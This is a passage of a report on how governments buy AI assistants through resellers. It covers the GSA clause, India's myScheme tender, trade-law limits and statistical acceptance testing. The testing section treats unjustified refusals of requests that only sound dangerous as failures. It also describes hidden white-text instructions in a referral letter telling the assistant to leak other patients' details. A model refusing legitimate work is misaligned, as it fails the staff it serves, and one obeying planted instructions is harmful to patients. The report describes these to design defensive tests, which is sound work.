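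The most useful comment for a ministry that buys through a reseller came from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, the trade association that had warned GSA in April. The association explained in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors only use or integrate a model. They cannot guarantee that the model is neutral, stop the developer's staff from reviewing content, or make the developer disclose how the system reached an answer. The association asked GSA to add a safe harbour protecting contractors from liability when a developer refuses to cooperate, and to require only "commercially reasonable efforts" to obtain information from developers.

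The contractors are right that they cannot control a model somebody else trained, but they choose which models to sell and can drop one whose developer refuses to sign. If GSA had granted the safe harbour, a contractor could have offered a model whose developer had made no commitments, then blamed the developer. The best argument against strict liability is the practical risk that small resellers will leave the market or sign without knowing whether they can comply.

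GSA largely adopted Nvidia's position on flow-down. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's head of external affairs, had written that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Under the final clause, a developer has no duties if its model runs on another company's servers and it never touches government data. GSA gave up little by agreeing to this, because its main aim was to protect data. A ministry that also wants test results and fault reports needs them from the developer, whoever holds the data. If it copies the final GSA wording, it should add a separate duty for the developer to supply them.

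GSA conceded less on vetting than the change of wording suggests. Under the final clause, the contractor must use "best efforts" to check its subcontractors and be able to show this with flow-down clauses, signed attestations and records of its checks. That is easier than being responsible for every provider's conduct, as the March version required. But "best efforts" is usually a demanding standard in American contract law, and the contractor still has to implement the clause.

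GSA narrowed the clause's scope in some places, dropping contractors' internal use of AI as the trade association had wanted, but widened it in another. Although the association had also asked for a wider exemption for office software with built-in assistants, the final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. This should interest ministries whose word processors have gained AI assistants through updates.

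After both rounds of comments, GSA still gave its clause precedence over commercial terms. The association had complained that this would override contractors' negotiated agreements with AI providers, and wanted precedence limited to the security and confidentiality of government data. GSA kept it for the whole clause, and also kept its own rules on data, notice of model changes and suspension of use, among others.

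GSA mostly gave way on requirements that would have forced suppliers to change how they train models, reveal trade secrets or control companies they have no power over, but mostly kept those that suppliers could meet by changing a contract or a setting. Some earlier critics welcomed the changes. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, calling the text "a significant improvement". The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, thought parts of it could still hamper technology companies that want to sell to government.

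An importing government can ask a developer for anything the developer already does under the GSA clause. The procedures are already written, so extending them to another customer takes little extra work. Some American terms may hurt importing governments, though. The June draft required contractors to certify whether the model had been configured to comply with non-US laws or policies. A rule like that gives a developer with federal customers a reason to refuse a foreign ministry's request to adapt the same model to local law.

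### How terms travel from ministry to developer

Suppose the health ministry asks for 30 days' notice before a new model replaces the one it tested, and its reseller agrees. The reseller buys the assistant through a cloud platform, whose standard partner agreement promises only to post changes on a website. Under a separate agreement, the developer gives the platform 14 days' notice. If the platform takes four days to post the news, the reseller has ten days at most, so it could never have given the ministry the 30 days it promised.

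The ministry can then claim damages from the reseller, but it still has only ten days to test the new model, and the claim is worth no more than the reseller can pay. A worse problem is that a reseller cannot grant some rights at all, such as the right to inspect the developer's offices, because it does not have them itself. Each company in the chain can pass on only what the company above it has agreed to give.

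Under the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's template terms, the seller is fully responsible for compliance whether or not it is a reseller. It warrants that it holds the intellectual property rights it grants, and it must include the relevant requirements in its subcontracts. If the buyer tells it to, it must also use any rights it has against subcontractors and other third parties. This last duty lets a ministry act against a developer through the reseller, but only as far as the reseller's own contract allows.

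An optional clause on resellers offers two arrangements. By default, the seller supplies the product itself. Alternatively, the seller arranges for the vendor to sign a separate contract with the buyer, on agreed terms or substantially the same terms as the main contract. The second arrangement gives the ministry a direct claim against whoever signs, which is the best result available to it. However, a foreign developer is unlikely to sign a 170-page Australian government contract for a $1.8 million order. It is more likely to sign a two-page letter to the ministry covering four or five duties.

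The template also provides that terms a user accepts by clicking "I agree" are not enforceable. This works well when the seller wrote those terms. It is less clear whether it works when a nurse accepts the developer's own terms on first login, because the developer never signed the Australian contract and could argue that it has a separate agreement with the user or the ministry. The ministry can ask the reseller to get the developer's written confirmation that its click-through terms will not apply to ministry accounts. It can also ask for accounts that don't show those terms.

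To avoid these gaps, the ministry can work out who is able to perform each promise and ask bidders for proof from that company.

| What the ministry wants | Who can deliver it | What to require with the bid |
|---|---|---|
| Help desk in the local language | Reseller | The reseller's own commitment |
| Notice before a model change | Developer, then platform | The notice periods in both upstream contracts |
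| Test results for the model | Developer | The developer's documents, or a letter promising them |
| A right to inspect | The company to be inspected | That company's signed consent |
| No click-through terms | Whoever runs the login page | Written confirmation that they will not apply |

If no bidder can provide the proof, the ministry learns before signing that it can't get the term. It can then shorten the notice period to one the developer and reseller can meet, or protect itself another way, such as by keeping the old system ready for the first week after a change.

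### What bidders changed in India's myScheme tender

Most tenders attract much less attention than the GSA clause, and the bidders are mainly resellers and service companies. India's myScheme website helps people find welfare schemes they qualify for. On 4 November 2024, the National e-Governance Division, part of the electronics and IT ministry, invited companies to supply and manage generative AI models for the site. The options included Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama. The division's *Corrigendum/Addendum* (2024), published on 27 November, answered bidders' queries and came with an amended tender. It was the fourth set of amendments in just over three weeks.

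The most visible changes were to the rules on who could bid. The original tender barred consortia. A bidder asked the division to allow them, and the amended version has a clause on consortia. Cloud providers wanted to bid directly instead of through partners, and others wanted credit for fewer years of experience or fewer past projects. The division revised the qualification rules and the scoring criteria.

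Bidders also asked for more models on the list. One requested Command R, from the Canadian developer Cohere, and another requested models from Nvidia. The division referred both to the amended tender. It answered "No Change" to requests to add a database and data-loading tools to the project.

In four queries, bidders asked for caps on penalties. The supplier stood to lose 5% of its monthly fee each time the billing dashboard failed to work as specified, and 15% if it misreported usage. Without a cap, several failures in one month could cost it the entire fee. The division again pointed bidders to its amendments. A ministry should expect this request and set a cap in the original tender, or bidders will add the risk to their price.

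Responsibility for security can pass from the bidder to a company that may not be signing the contract. In one exchange, a bidder thought its job was only to monitor security, using tools the government would provide, but the division replied that the model's maker or its authorised channel partner would ensure security. Another bidder complained that because the models would come from several clouds, someone would have to choose safeguards and evaluation tools with care, and that the tender did not settle who would pay for extra services on each platform.

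The division also asked for little on price. It wanted "substantial discounts" from the published list price, which it defined as discounts above 1%. Most of the bidders appear to have been intermediaries, so the exchange does not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic would have accepted the Indian government's terms. It does show that resellers bargain over eligibility, the list of products and how much they can lose.

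### Ways to strengthen the buyer's position

One option is a single agreement for the whole government. A government with 200,000 office staff would spend $72 million a year at $30 per user per month. That is only 0.36% of OpenAI's 2025 figure, but it is enough for the developer to send its own negotiators. In 2024, Britain's central purchasing agency made a five-year agreement of this kind with Microsoft that covers the public sector and includes the Copilot assistant. In the United States, GSA's OneGov programme negotiates prices with suppliers for all federal agencies. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) describes a deal with a Maryland firm that offers discounts on software licences and pilots until September 2028.

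A direct agreement can take the reseller out of the chain, leaving one fewer place where terms get lost. But negotiators may concentrate on the discount, since a minister can announce it, so a central agency should refuse to sign until the supplier has accepted the government's compulsory clauses. The agreement should also leave room for at least one competing supplier, or it will create the dependence it is meant to prevent.

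The GovAI Coalition's members in American local government share documents but still buy separately. A supplier that has filled in the coalition's FactSheet for one city can reuse most of it for the next, so each further request takes less work. But the members have not jointly committed to refuse suppliers that reject their terms, so a vendor can turn down one city and sell to its neighbour. The shared paperwork therefore helps more with terms that suppliers find tedious than with terms they oppose.

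Countries could also buy together. The Pan American Health Organization's Revolving Fund has bought vaccines for countries in the Americas since the late 1970s, which lets small states order alongside large ones. Vaccines suit this arrangement because every country needs much the same product. An AI assistant would be harder to buy jointly because it has to work with each country's languages, data rules and existing software, and the governments would have to agree on whose law governs the contract.

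A less ambitious version, in which five or six governments agree on the same short list of clauses but run separate tenders, would probably achieve more. The developer's lawyers would then have one text to review, and several sales would depend on it. Any government that dropped the clauses to get a faster deal would weaken the others' bargaining position, so they would need to tell each other when a supplier asks for an exception.

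Running an open-weight model gives a ministry an alternative that no developer can withdraw. The gap in ability between open-weight and closed models is now fairly small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). A lag of this size hardly matters for drafting letters and summarising guidelines.

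The cost looks manageable too. If AI chips rent for $3 an hour each, an eight-chip server costs about $210,000 a year (8 × $3 × 8,760 hours). The number of servers depends on the model and how heavily staff use it, but even four would cost less than half of the $1.8 million. Finding engineers to run the system securely is likely to be harder than paying for the chips.

A ministry that hosts its own model gains a developer's freedom but also has to do a developer's work of testing the model, fixing faults, investigating incidents and deciding when to upgrade. It can pay a local company to do much of this. Because that company controls the servers, it can honestly promise notice, logs and inspection, but it cannot vouch for how the developer trained the model. Some governments will object to a Chinese model on security grounds, and for them the lag that matters is that of American models.

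Even a ministry that prefers a commercial assistant gains from trying an open-weight model. A three-month pilot with 50 staff would show which tasks the model can handle and what it would cost to run. The ministry could then truthfully tell bidders that it has an alternative.

None of these arrangements can force a developer to sell its strongest model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing the model's hacking ability (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). In June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A contract for a developer's "latest model" covers only the latest one the developer chooses to offer in that country. The health ministry would do better to specify how well the assistant must perform on the ministry's own letters, summaries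 and translations, and let any model that meets the standard compete.

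## Writing tender requirements that procurement and trade law permit

Once the health ministry knows how well its assistant must perform, it can write that into a tender in four ways. An eligibility condition sets which companies may bid. A pass-or-fail specification applies to the product, and the panel rejects any bid that does not meet it. Bids earn marks on a scored criterion, so a bidder can make up for a weak answer on one criterion with a strong answer on another. A contract condition is a promise about what the supplier will do after signing, and every bidder accepts it by bidding.

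### Where each demand belongs

Any requirement the ministry would not give up for a lower price should be a specification or a contract condition. If incident reporting is instead scored, at 5 marks out of 100, a bidder can refuse it, lose the 5 marks and still win. Scoring appeals to officials because it spares them from deciding which requirements are essential.

| Demand | Place in the tender | Why |
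|---|---|---|
| Able to support 5,000 users | Eligibility condition | Concerns the company's capacity |
| Logs of questions and answers; an off switch | Specification | The product has them or it doesn't |
| Accuracy on the ministry's own letters and translations | Specification up to a minimum, scored above it | Below some level the tool is useless; above it, better is worth paying for |
| Quality of the safety evidence | Scored criterion | Bidders differ by degree |
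| Notice of incidents and model changes | Contract condition | Concerns future conduct, which nobody can test at the bidding stage |

In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) similarly sort demands into mandatory requirements, evaluation criteria and conditions for acceptance. In their example, a case-handling system must let a human operator override every AI recommendation, and must log both the recommendation and the final decision. They also show how to make a vague demand usable. A panel cannot reject a bidder on the word "explainable" alone, so the tender should specify which outputs the system must explain, to whom, and whether in real time or during a later audit. They drew their scheme from earlier research and have not tried it in a real tender.

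Eligibility conditions need the most legal care, because they remove bidders before anyone looks at the product. The main international text is the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, a treaty under which member governments open their larger tenders to each other's suppliers. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Revised Agreement on Government Procurement* (2019) limits these conditions to what is essential to show that a supplier has the legal, financial, commercial and technical capacity for the job. Buyers may ask for relevant experience where the work requires it, but may not insist that the supplier has already won a contract from a particular government.

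The agreement also lets a buyer exclude a supplier when there is evidence of false declarations or of serious or persistent failures under an earlier contract. A ministry can use this to give its questionnaires more weight by making every answer about the model a formal declaration. A bidder that invents a test result then risks exclusion from later tenders as well as the current one.

### Weights and pass marks

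Suppose two resellers meet all the mandatory requirements. Bidder A scores 100 on price and 30 on safety, and bidder B scores 70 on price and 90 on safety. The ministry multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results.

| Weights | Bidder A | Bidder B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 70%, safety 30% | 70 + 9 = 79 | 49 + 27 = 76 | A |
| Price 60%, safety 40% | 60 + 12 = 72 | 42 + 36 = 78 | B |

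A leads by 30 points on price and B leads by 60 on safety, so they tie when price has two-thirds of the weight and safety has one-third. The ministry buys A, the cheaper product, if price has more weight than that, and B, the safer one, if it has less.

The weights also determine how much extra the ministry will pay. Many buyers give the lowest bid 100 marks and mark the others in proportion. Under that formula, B's score of 70 means B charges about 43% more than A. If A bids $1.8 million a year, B bids about $2.57 million, and moving ten points of weight from price to safety costs the ministry about $770,000 a year. Officials should run a few invented bids through the formula before they publish it, because the agreement requires buyers to state the relative importance of their criteria in the tender documents and to send any later change to all participating suppliers in time for them to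 revise their bids.

A pass mark of 50 on safety would exclude A whatever the weighting. That protects the ministry from a cheap, badly documented product, but it can leave no bidders, or only one that knows it has no rival. The ministry can reduce this risk by trying the marking scheme on two or three products already on the market. It should also expect a bidder that scored 48 to challenge the mark. A plain requirement, such as "test results for the model version offered, on each of the three tasks", is easier to defend than a panel's opinion that an answer deserved 48.

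Nominal prices make a pass mark close to essential. If a developer bids $1, the price OpenAI charged US agencies, it gets all the price marks and every normal bid gets almost none. With price weighted at 60%, the $1 bidder would have 60 points and its rivals could earn at most about 40, so it would win even with a safety score of zero. The ministry should therefore compare prices over the whole contract, including any renewal years, and state this in the tender. The agreement also allows a buyer to ask a bidder with an abnormally low price to show that it can perform the contract.

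### Evidence to ask for

The panel needs evidence to score, and the easiest to obtain is a vendor form such as the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions. Kuehnert and colleagues collected all 39 completed FactSheets submitted to the coalition by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored each FactSheet on a three-point scale devised by the Center for Democracy & Technology.

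Vendors did best at describing what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 earning the top mark. On training data, 22 earned the lowest mark, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". On performance, 21 gave no results, though 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy. Some vendors reported a figure, such as 90% accuracy in "internal testing", without describing the test. None had used a publicly available set of test questions, so a city could not compare products.

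The interviews suggest two reasons. The coalition publishes many of the forms, so vendors treated them as advertising and worried that competitors would read any technical details. Many vendors had also built their product on someone else's foundation model and did not know what data it had been trained on.

A tender can partly address the first reason by making the answers compulsory, allowing a confidential annex and penalising false statements, none of which applied to these voluntary public forms. It is unknown how much fuller the answers would be. The researchers had volunteered in the coalition and recruited from its circle, so their vendors were probably more willing to disclose than most.

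Better incentives do not help a reseller that lacks the information. Some interviewees suggested adding standard entries for the most common foundation models. A central purchasing agency could go further by keeping one file on each model, which the developer would fill in once and every reseller would cite.

A tender should ask bidders for the system's share of correct answers, the number and source of the test questions, the model version, the test date, and who ran the test. It should also state that a percentage without these details earns no marks. If it only asks bidders to "describe how you measure performance", they can answer with general assurances.

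Buyers need enough expertise to interpret even good answers from vendors. *Transparency in the procurement of algorithmic systems*, published in March 2023 by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, reports on two workshops the forum held with 23 vendors and buyers. Some buyers could not interpret performance figures, and some procurement teams simply asked vendors whether a product contained an algorithm. Vendors complained that rivals quoted whichever measure made their product look best. They also received template questionnaires full of questions irrelevant to their products.

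That is thin evidence, and Sanchez-Graells, in *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?*, noted that the forum did not make clear whether any of the buyers were public bodies. Given the shortage of digital skills in government, he saw no reason to think public buyers would do better. He concluded that only a buyer with technical ability equal to the supplier's could try to dictate terms, and that most public buyers can't hope to reach that level. He is probably right about training data and security. For everyday quality, a buyer needs less technical ability, since a panel can compare two assistants on the same 200 letters without knowing how either model works. The ministry has to plan such tests of the bidders' claims before it publishes the tender.

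**Certificates and standards.** Kuehnert and colleagues found that public bodies that can't judge technical answers often fall back on certificates. The most relevant one here is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and division of responsibilities. A certificate shows that an outside auditor checked the company's management system, but not that the product gives correct answers, and it does not replace the ministry's own audit rights. The panel should read the scope statement, which names the company and the activities the auditor looked at, because a reseller's certificate does not cover the developer. Making the certificate compulsory may shut out small local firms, so it is safer to award marks for it or to accept it as one way of proving good management.

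IEEE 3119-2025, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, sets out a process for buying AI, from defining the problem to evaluating vendors and negotiating and monitoring the contract. A ministry with no process of its own could adopt it, but asking bidders to comply with it would make little sense because it is written for the buyer.

Laws in other countries already require large developers to produce a good deal of documentation about their models, and an importing government can ask for the same documents.

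| Law | Documents | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Public summary of training content; technical information for companies that build on the model; safety framework and risk assessment for the most capable models | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework and a report with each new frontier model | Since January 2026 |
| California's AB 2013 | Public summary of the data used to train generative AI | Since January 2026 |
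| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety framework | From January 2027 |

The two training-data summaries cover the question that vendors answered worst on their FactSheets. The safety frameworks are less useful to a health ministry because they deal mainly with catastrophic risks, such as help with building weapons, and are no use to a nurse who needs a leaflet translated correctly.

Unpublished documents are harder to get. In *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, Okoro and Radeljić (2026) used legal analysis and business scenarios to examine how organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt are placed. They warn that a customer outside the EU may not get complete information, because of intellectual property, security concerns or weak contractual rights. They also found that existing rules in the four countries, such as those on data protection and cybersecurity, do not specify who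 must supply evidence of compliance.

The EU Act requires model developers to give technical information to companies that build their models into AI systems. A reseller that also sells such a system in Europe may already hold these documents, and the tender can ask whether it may share them. The bidder should confirm that the documents describe the version the ministry will receive, since a developer may offer different models in different countries. The contract should set out the required content instead of citing the foreign law, so that the ministry still gets the documents if that law is weakened.

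### What procurement law rules out

Many procurement laws, including those of the EU and Britain, require criteria to relate to the subject matter of the contract. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Dutch province's tender for coffee machines, which had named the Max Havelaar fair trade label. The court accepted that a buyer may favour fair trade products, but held that the province should have listed the standards behind the label and accepted other proof that a product met them. It also held that the province could not demand in general terms that bidders be socially responsible companies.

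The same limit applies to AI tenders. The ministry can ask how the developer tested the model it is buying, but it can't award marks for the developer's lobbying, research budget, or promises about models the ministry will never use. This restricts regulation by contract, because a government can't lawfully use an order for AI office assistants to set safety rules for everything else the developer builds.

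The Agreement on Government Procurement also requires buyers, where appropriate, to specify what a product should do instead of how it is designed, and to use international standards where these exist. They must not name a trademark or producer unless there is no other clear way to describe the need, and then they must add words such as "or equivalent". A tender for "5,000 ChatGPT licences" would normally break that rule, but a ministry that needs patient leaflets in Māori could require translation at a stated level of accuracy without breaking it, even if only two products could meet the requirement.

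Suppliers can advise on the specification, but the ministry must not take advice from an interested company in a way that shuts out competition. If a ministry lets a developer draft the safety requirements, that developer may be the only one that meets them.

Under the agreement, a member government must treat the suppliers and products of other members no worse than its own, and it must not treat one locally established company worse than another because of foreign ownership. It also must not demand offsets, the agreement's term for conditions such as local content, investment or technology licensing. So a member can't give a language model extra marks for being national, or require the winning bidder to open a local research centre. Developing countries may negotiate temporary exceptions when they join.

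The agreement normally requires buyers to allow at least 40 days for bidding. For ordinary commercial products, which probably include AI subscriptions, a buyer can cut this to 13 days, or 10 if it also accepts bids electronically. Ten days is too short for a reseller to get a signed letter from a developer abroad, so a ministry that wants such letters should allow the full 40. If it wants to negotiate terms, it should also say so in the tender notice, because otherwise it can negotiate only when no bid is obviously the best.

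### Which governments these rules bind

The Office of the US Trade Representative lists 21 parties to the agreement, counting the EU as one, and North Macedonia has joined since. No government joined in 2025, according to the trade blog Djaghe. Of the eight governments compared at the start of this report, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are members, while Brazil, Chile, India and Kenya are not. WTO Plurilaterals' *Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA)* lists India and Chile as observers, along with Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. It still shows Brazil, which withdrew its application in 2023, as negotiating to join.

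Members apply the rules only to the public bodies, services and contract values listed in their own schedules. The usual threshold for central government is 130,000 International Monetary Fund special drawing rights, or roughly $180,000. The health ministry's order is worth ten times that.

A government outside the agreement can still be bound by such rules. Chile, Malaysia and Vietnam belong to the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) (UK government, *Joint ministerial statement on Costa Rica’s accession process to the CPTPP*, 2026). Its procurement chapter, reproduced in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, has similar rules on specifications and equal treatment. In its July 2025 trade deal with the UK, India agreed to open some of its tenders to British suppliers.

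Kenya has more room because it is outside the WTO's procurement agreement, and the WTO's general rules on goods and services largely exempt government purchases. A Kenyan ministry is therefore bound mainly by Kenya's constitution and procurement statute. It could prefer a local model if Kenyan law allowed it, but it would still have to ask whether the model was good enough. India is also outside the agreement, and its myScheme tender listed acceptable models by name.

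### Lists of banned systems

Some governments exclude particular AI products outright. On 4 February 2025 the head of Australia's Department of Home Affairs issued a mandatory security direction, announced in the department's *PSPF Direction Update* (2025). It required federal bodies to prevent the use or installation of products, apps and web services from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Later that month the department issued a similar direction on the Russian security company Kaspersky, which also required agencies to remove existing copies. In October 2025 the government moved to a single list for its departments. Cyber Daily reported that a further direction told them to remove products on the "Deny List" of a federal technology standard.

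A direction of this kind binds agencies, so the government needs a contract clause to bind their suppliers. Mallesons' *The DTA's Model AI Clauses* examines the clause that the Digital Transformation Agency wrote for companies that use AI while providing a service. The seller must not use a banned AI system and must make sure that nobody in its supply chain does, including companies it deals with only indirectly. A subcontractor's programmer who asked DeepSeek to fix some code for the project would put the seller in breach. The law firm points out that sellers would have to monitor their supply chains and may not currently do so in a way that an auditor could check.

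The clause bans only the products the buyer lists in its own specification, so if the buyer leaves the list blank, it bans nothing. Mallesons therefore advises agencies to refer to the Home Affairs list as updated from time to time. The buyer should then settle what happens when the government adds a product during a contract, including how many days the supplier has to replace it and who pays.

The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* covers anything DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly". This could include a copy of DeepSeek's open-weight model that a Melbourne company runs on its own servers, even though no data would leave the country. It may or may not include another company's model built by further training DeepSeek's. A ministry that may want an open-weight model as its alternative to a commercial supplier needs a list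 that specifies whether self-hosted copies and models derived from them are covered.

Global Trade Alert's *Australia*, an entry in a database of trade measures, classes the DeepSeek ban as a procurement restriction aimed at one firm and gives no end date. The ban is unlikely to breach the WTO's procurement agreement, because China is still negotiating to join, so its suppliers have no right to equal treatment under it. A ban on a Japanese or Canadian developer would need a justification. The agreement has an exception for purchases that are indispensable for national security or defence, and members have wide discretion in using it. The exception would cover an intelligence agency's purchase more easily than a tourism board's purchase of a chatbot.

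Excluding specific products is also safer than excluding nationalities. The agreement forbids excluding a locally established reseller because of its foreign ownership, which a rule against any bidder with Chinese shareholders could do. If the rule covers only one product, the reseller can offer another. Governments outside the agreement have more freedom, and India's 2020 order on bidders from neighbouring countries was based on nationality.

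### Source code and digital trade agreements

Digital trade agreements often forbid governments from demanding source code, the human-readable text of a program, as a condition of selling software in their country. The CPTPP has such an article for mass-market software. The English text of the original treaty, in Thư Viện Pháp Luật's *Hiệp định TPP* (2015), excludes government procurement from the whole digital chapter. One of the article's own exceptions, reproduced in Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, allows source-code terms in "commercially negotiated contracts". A ministry is safer relying on the general exclusion, because a bidder could argue that a compulsory tender clause was not negotiated.

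Other trade texts have different exemptions. The UK government's published chapter of its agreement with Australia exempts information that a government holds, or that someone processes for it, from the ban on demanding source code. That protects a ministry's rules for its own records, but a demand to see a developer's code would need a separate exclusion. A 2024 draft of a WTO agreement on online trade, in Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Electronic Commerce*, excluded government procurement altogether.

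Where a trade agreement excludes procurement, a government buyer can ask for things that the country's legislature could not require of every company. The exclusion covers only what the government buys for its own use. If the health ministry told private clinics to use only models whose code it had inspected, it would be regulating, and the agreement's ban on requiring access to source code would apply.

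The United States has been writing similar terms into its recent bilateral deals. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)* it signed with Malaysia on 26 October 2025, published by Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, covers more than source code. Malaysia may not make American companies hand over "other proprietary knowledge", presumably including a model's trained parameters, as a condition of doing business. It also may not require them to use or prefer a particular technology. But the article does not apply to government procurement, so a Malaysian ministry can still put such demands in a tender.

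Other parts of the deal have no such exclusion. Malaysia must not discriminate against American digital services, although a footnote preserves its right to regulate in the public interest. A tender that gave extra marks to non-American models could draw a complaint under that rule, but one that tested every model the same way should be safe. State-owned companies must not discriminate against American goods or services in their commercial purchases, which matters if a state-owned hospital group or power company buys its own AI.

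Under the deal, if the United States restricts imports of another country's good or service on security grounds and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt an equivalent measure or agree on a timetable for one. An American import ban on a Chinese AI service could therefore also remove that service from Malaysian tenders. Officials should check whether the deal is in force before relying on any of its articles. The United States signed a similar agreement with Cambodia the same day. The Malaysian text excludes procurement from only one article, so ministries in other countries should check each article of their own government's deal for an exclusion.

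## Testing the model before acceptance and after every change

A tender can lawfully require leaflets translated to a stated level of accuracy, and every bidder will promise that. To find out who can deliver, the health ministry has to test each assistant on some of the ministry's own work and mark the results. It makes sense to do this twice. During evaluation, the ministry gives every bidder's product a short test on the same cases. After the award, it runs the full test on the winner's product, set up as staff will use it, and pays nothing until the product passes.

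### Tasks, cases and markers

The test plan starts with the tasks staff will use the model for most, which in this ministry are drafting letters, summarising clinical guidelines and translating leaflets. Each task needs a yes-or-no question for the marker. Would a supervisor send this letter after light editing? Does the summary change a dose or leave out a warning? Would a patient who read only the translation follow the leaflet's advice correctly?

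The test cases should come from the ministry's files, with names removed, in roughly the mix that staff deal with, including badly scanned referrals and complaints containing four questions. If officials write tidy new questions for the test instead, the model will tend to perform better than it would on real cases.

If staff write in one language and patients read three others, speakers of each language should supply and judge the test cases for it. Models are usually weaker in languages with little text online, and an average over all languages can hide a bad result in one.

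Two people should mark each answer separately, without knowing which product wrote it. The ministry can get a baseline by mixing in letters written by its own staff. If supervisors would reject 6% of their colleagues' letters, requiring a 1% rejection rate from the machine is probably unrealistic, and accepting 15% would lower the standard. Another AI model can do the first round of marking, as long as people re-mark a sample and no bidder supplies the model.

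The tender should include the tasks, the pass marks and a few sample cases, so that bidders know what to expect. The ministry should keep the actual test cases secret.

### How many cases are enough

Some errors, such as a summary that changes a dose, are so serious that the ministry will accept none in the test. But a clean result doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance is 5%, which is about 3/n for small rates. With 150 clean cases, the ministry can be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, and with 300, below 1%. One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

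These limits hold only if the test cases resemble real ones. If 5,000 staff each ask five questions a day, even a 1% failure rate means 250 bad answers daily.

A rule that allows no failures also rejects some good products. An assistant that makes the error once in 200 answers has a 22% chance of passing 300 cases without a failure, and one that makes it once in 1,000 has a 74% chance. The ministry should therefore use this rule only for errors that the nurse reading the answer would probably not notice.

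For everyday errors, the ministry can set a limit instead. Suppose it would accept an assistant that gets 5% of letters wrong but not one that gets 8% wrong. The limit and the number of test cases determine how often each would pass.

| Rule | Chance of passing if 5% of letters are bad | Chance of passing if 8% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 bad letters in 200 | 58% | 7% |
| At most 15 bad letters in 200 | 96% | 46% |
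| At most 39 bad letters in 600 | 96% | 10% |

If the ministry tests with 200 letters, it must either reject the good assistant four times in ten or accept the poor one almost half the time. With 600 letters, it can tell them apart fairly well.

The contract should also limit retests. Under the strictest rule in the table, the poor assistant has a 7% chance of passing on one attempt, but about a 19% chance of passing at least once in three attempts with fresh cases.

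A full test for the health ministry might look like this:

| Test | Cases | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 600 | At most 39 that a supervisor would not send |
| Guideline summaries | 300 | None that changes a dose or drops a warning |
| Leaflet translations | 150 in each of three languages | None that would mislead a patient about safety |
| Dangerous requests | 300 | No harmful answer |
| Documents with hidden instructions | 150 | None obeyed |

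That is 1,800 cases. If two markers each spend five minutes on every case, they work 300 hours in total, or about eight weeks of one person's time. If they are paid $40 an hour, the ministry spends $12,000, which is less than 1% of the first year's bill.

### Harmful answers, hidden instructions and unequal treatment

The ministry did not buy the assistant for diagnosis, but nurses may ask it for one anyway. Before testing, officials have to decide how it should respond. It could decline, or list possibilities and tell the nurse to consult a doctor. Either is defensible, but markers can't score the answers until officials have chosen.

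Alongside the dangerous requests, the test should include a few that only sound dangerous, such as a pharmacist asking about a lethal dose to prevent an overdose. An assistant that refuses these is no use to staff, who will go back to the free tools on their phones. The markers should count an unjustified refusal as a failure.

Security testing covers malicious instructions, which often arrive inside ordinary documents. A referral letter might contain a line in white text on a white background that tells the assistant to add other patients' details to its summary. The nurse can't see the line, but the model processes it like any other text. Testers plant such lines in letters, web pages and attachments and check whether the assistant follows them.

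The 3/n rule is of little use here because it assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of what will happen, whereas an attacker keeps trying until something works and then reuses it. So 150 failed attacks show little more than that the obvious tricks don't work. Limiting what the assistant can reach is better protection. If it can open only the document in front of the nurse, a successful attacker can steal little.

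Testers can check for unequal treatment of patients by sending the model two copies of a letter that differ only in name, sex or home district. Any difference in tone or in the help offered then probably comes from that change or from the ordinary variation between answers to the same question. Running each pair several times shows how large that variation is.

Comparing an assistant's accuracy across languages takes more test cases than most buyers expect. If it mistranslates 5% of leaflets into one language and 15% into another, a test with about 140 cases in each language will detect the difference four times out of five. If the rates are 5% and 8%, the ministry needs about 1,060 cases in each language for the same chance of detecting it. A ministry that can't test that many in every language should at least report each language's results separately and avoid claiming that the assistant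 is equally accurate in all of them.

### Testing the product that staff will use

The reseller adds standing instructions, a search function, filters and settings to the model, and any of them can change the assistant's answers. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises private buyers to try out their testing route during the pilot, because a demonstration on a separate connection to the model is weak evidence of how the service the business will use performs. Likewise, a ministry whose reseller offers a "test environment" should ask how it differs from the real one.

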